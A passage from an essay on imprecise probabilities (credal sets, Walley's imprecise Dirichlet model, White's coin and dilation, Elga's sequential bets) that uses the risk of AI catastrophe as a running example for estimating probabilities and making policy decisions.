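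### Beliefs with more than one probability

A less drastic response is to keep probabilities but use a set of them, called an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a set as a committee in which each member has a precise probability for every claim and revises it by Bayes' theorem. The person believes only what all the members agree on.

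How people choose between bets is one reason to think that some beliefs are like this. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more likely than blue, and the second requires the opposite, so no single assignment of probabilities explains both. Both are consistent with a committee whose members give blue a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3, if the person prefers bets with known odds.

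Slightly raising the prize on a bet can show whether someone really thinks an event is 50% likely or has no idea. Suppose someone has no preference between a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays $100 if countries sign a treaty on AI by 2030. If they really put the treaty at 50%, they should prefer the second bet once its prize rises to $101. If they still have no preference, they are unable to compare how likely the two events are, which is different from thinking them equally likely.

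In the shrinkage formula, a range of anchors produces a range of estimates. With anchors from 0.38% to 50% and w at 0.5, an estimate of 10% becomes a range from 5.2% to 30%.

Norton rejects sets of probabilities as a description of complete ignorance because they don't stay the same when every claim is swapped with its negation. If three outcomes have a probability of one third each, their negations have two thirds each, so after the swap the three outcomes would add up to 200%. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, replies that the requirement should apply to the set as a whole. For every member that assigns extinction 10%, another should assign it 90%. A set that contains every possible probability meets this condition and doesn't favour any list of outcomes.

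### Walley's bounds

In the 1990s, the statistician Peter Walley developed the imprecise Dirichlet model, a method that calculates a range from data. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) explains it with Walley's example of a closed bag of coloured marbles. Someone draws six marbles, which are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. The problem is to find the probability that the next one is red.

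The extended version of Laplace's rule adds one imaginary marble of each colour. If the colours are "red" and "other", the answer is 2/8, or 25%. If there are ten possible colours, it is 2/16, or 12.5%. The person hasn't seen inside the bag, so they don't know how many colours to count.

Walley also adds imaginary marbles, but fixes only their total number, s, and considers every way of dividing them among the colours. The lowest probability of red comes from making none of them red, and the highest from making all of them red. If the event has happened n times in N cases, the bounds for the next case are

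n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s)

With s = 2, the bounds for red are 1/8 and 3/8, or 12.5% and 37.5%. They stay the same if the person merges blue and green or adds purple to the list, because neither change affects n, N or s.

With no data, the bounds are 0 and 100%. If the event happened in none of 100 cases, such as the hundred major inventions, they are 0 and 2%. The range also distinguishes ignorance from balanced evidence. Laplace's rule gives 50% both for a coin that nobody has tossed and for one that has landed heads 100 times and tails 100 times, but the range is 0 to 100% for the first coin and 49.5% to 50.5% for the second.

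The value of s determines how quickly the range narrows. The width of the range is s/(N + s), so it takes s cases to halve the initial width. If s were close to zero, a single harmless invention would be enough to put the risk from the next one near 0%. If s were enormous, a million cases would hardly narrow the range. Bernard reports that the usual suggestions for s are 1 and 2. After a hundred harmless inventions, the upper bound is 1% with s = 1 and 2% with s = 2.

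The method solves the problem of the list of outcomes, but someone still has to choose the cases. For 12 successor species that all replaced their predecessors, the range is 86% to 100%, compared with 0 to 2% for inventions. The calculation also assumes that the past cases and the next one are random draws from the same population, or at least that their order doesn't matter, and this is false if inventions are becoming more powerful.

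Short records give ranges too wide to be useful. If we count the four years since the release of ChatGPT as four cases, the chance of an AI catastrophe within the next ten years lies between 0 and 90%.

### Why total ignorance never learns

A person whose range for some claim is 0 to 100% can't narrow it by looking at evidence. The range can be treated as a committee with one member for each probability in it. Suppose the members see something that is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The member at 20% moves to 50%, and the one at 50% moves to 80%. But the member at 0.25% moves only to about 1%, and for any value above zero, however small, some member started low enough to end there. The committee still covers everything from 0 to 100%, and more evidence of the same kind won't change that.

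Walley accepts this. He considers complete ignorance a trivial state of little practical use, and recommends starting from something close to it instead. If the range is 1% to 99%, evidence that is 10,000 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't raises the bottom of the range to 99%, so every probability in the range is then close to certainty.

His own model starts with a range of 0 to 100% for the next marble, but the range still narrows as marbles are drawn, because the model leaves out members that barely respond to evidence. Each member's prior carries the weight of only s observations, so two or three marbles are enough to change its estimate considerably.

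Excluding stubborn or extreme members requires a reason, though. People adopt ranges because their evidence doesn't justify anything more precise, and it may not justify the exclusions either. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that the failure to learn is a more general problem than it seems.

Choosing the ends of the range is similarly difficult. In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No single probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems right, so defenders of ranges might recommend 20% to 80%. Carr asks what evidence could favour that range over 20% to 80.001%. She would rather keep a precise credence and be uncertain about which credence the evidence supports.

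Her objection also applies to AI, since nobody can say why a range should stop at 50% and not at 55%. A defender of ranges can reply that choosing rough limits is less arbitrary than choosing one exact number inside them. This seems right when small changes to the limits don't affect what anyone does. But people can't rely on intuition to set the limits, because the outcomes listed in a question influence the ranges they state.

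### White's coin

White, who defended the principle of indifference, also argues that ranges lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a person has no idea whether a claim is true, so their range for it is 0 to 100%. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin and writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. The friend then covers the markings that show which side is heads and tosses the coin, which lands with "true" facing up.

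1. Before the toss, the person's credence in heads was 50%, because the coin is fair.
2. Seeing the word "true" doesn't seem to reveal anything about heads, because the person has no idea whether the claim is true. Their credence in heads should still be 50%.
3. The side that says "true" is the heads side exactly if the claim is true. Their credence in the claim must now equal their credence in heads.
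4. The toss gives no information about the claim itself, so their credence in it should still be 0 to 100%.

These statements can't all be correct, since 50% isn't the same as 0 to 100%. White concludes that the person shouldn't have had a range to begin with. The blog post *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) first presented the argument as a case for 50%, but a correction notes that it counts only against ranges. The right credence might be some other precise number.

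Defenders of ranges reject the second statement. After seeing "true", a committee member who puts the claim at 90% should move to 90% for heads, and a member at 10% should move to 10%. The toss is therefore relevant for every member except the one at exactly 50%, though members above 50% raise their probability of heads and members below 50% lower it. Once they have all revised, the committee's range for heads has widened from exactly 50% to the full 0 to 100%, an effect philosophers call dilation.

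The same widening happens if the coin shows "false". The person therefore knows before the toss that their credence in heads will soon be 0 to 100%, and White thinks they should already have that credence. But each member plans consistently. The one at 90% expects to be at 90% for heads if the coin shows "true" and at 10% if it shows "false". The two results are equally likely, so the average is 50%.

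The result seems less strange if the coin decides whether an informant tells the truth. Someone hears "AI will cause a catastrophe" from an informant who lies half the time, at random. The informant told the truth if AI will cause a catastrophe and lied if it won't, so a listener who has no idea whether AI will cause one also has no idea whether the informant lied.

Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that evidence can also make people less opinionated under a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't just a defect of ranges. White's example is still a warning that a range on one question can spread to others. If the range for catastrophe is 1% to 19%, hearing the informant's statement changes the probability that the informant is honest from 50% to that same range. The result is wider, but it clearly favours the view that the informant is lying.

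### Deciding with a range

A person with one probability can choose the option with the highest expected value. With a range, which option that is may depend on which probability in the range is used, so the person needs another rule.

Consider a government that values the loss from extinction at $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each of 8 billion people. It can spend $200 billion on a measure that would remove one thousandth of the risk. If the probability of extinction is p, the expected benefit is p × $8 trillion, so the measure is worth its price if p is above 2.5%. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore future generations.)

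Suppose the government's adviser is the person at 1%, whose range after shrinkage is 0.7% to 25.5%. The expected benefit is then between about $55 billion and $2 trillion. The government pays if it chooses the option with the best worst case, which means using the top of the range, but not if it chooses the option with the best possible case, which means using the bottom. Under a third rule, one option beats another only if it is better at every probability in the range, so the government may do either. Benétreau-Dupin lists five such rules and doesn't try to choose among them.

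Elga, who defended the equal-weight view, argued in 2010 that ranges also cause trouble when people make several decisions in a row. Someone has no idea how a coin is biased, and receives two offers, one after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if the coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails.
- Bet B wins $15 if the coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails.

Together the bets guarantee a profit of $5. But the expected value of each one alone ranges from −$10 to $15, so a rule that requires unanimity lets the person refuse A and then refuse B. Elga thought that no rule for ranges could forbid this. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and others showed that Elga hadn't established this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he has acknowledged the point. However, the rule that forbids refusing both bets gives counterintuitive results in other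 cases.

A person could avoid these problems by taking a weighted average of the committee members' probabilities. But that is the mixed anchor again, and the person would have to defend the weights.

### When the choice makes no difference

When every plausible anchor leads to the same decision, the adviser doesn't need to choose one. Suppose the government's measure costs $10 billion instead of $200 billion. It is then worth its price if the probability of extinction is above 0.125%. The adviser's own estimate of 1% and every anchor in the table for the same event are above that threshold. Shrinkage can't move the estimate past an anchor, so the estimate stays above 0.125% for any mix of these anchors and any value of w, and the government should pay.

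At $200 billion, the anchor can matter. The adviser can find the value at which the decision changes by solving the shrinkage formula for the anchor:

pivotal anchor = (break-even probability − (1 − w) × old estimate)/w

With a break-even probability of 2.5%, an old estimate of 1% and w at 0.5, the pivotal anchor is 4%. The adviser only needs to decide whether the right anchor is above or below 4%. They don't need to choose between 0.38% and 3%, because both are below 4% and so count against the measure. If they mix the 1.8% average with the 50% anchor, they need to decide whether the 50% anchor deserves a weight of more than about 0.05.

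For an adviser at 90%, the formula gives a pivotal anchor of −85%, which is impossible. Even an anchor of zero would leave the estimate at 45%, so this adviser should recommend the measure whatever anchor they prefer. With the lowest anchor in the table, 0.38%, they should still recommend it until w reaches about 0.98.

The method assumes that people agree on what the measure would do. If some think it would reduce the risk and others think it would increase the risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead, agreeing on an anchor won't settle the decision.
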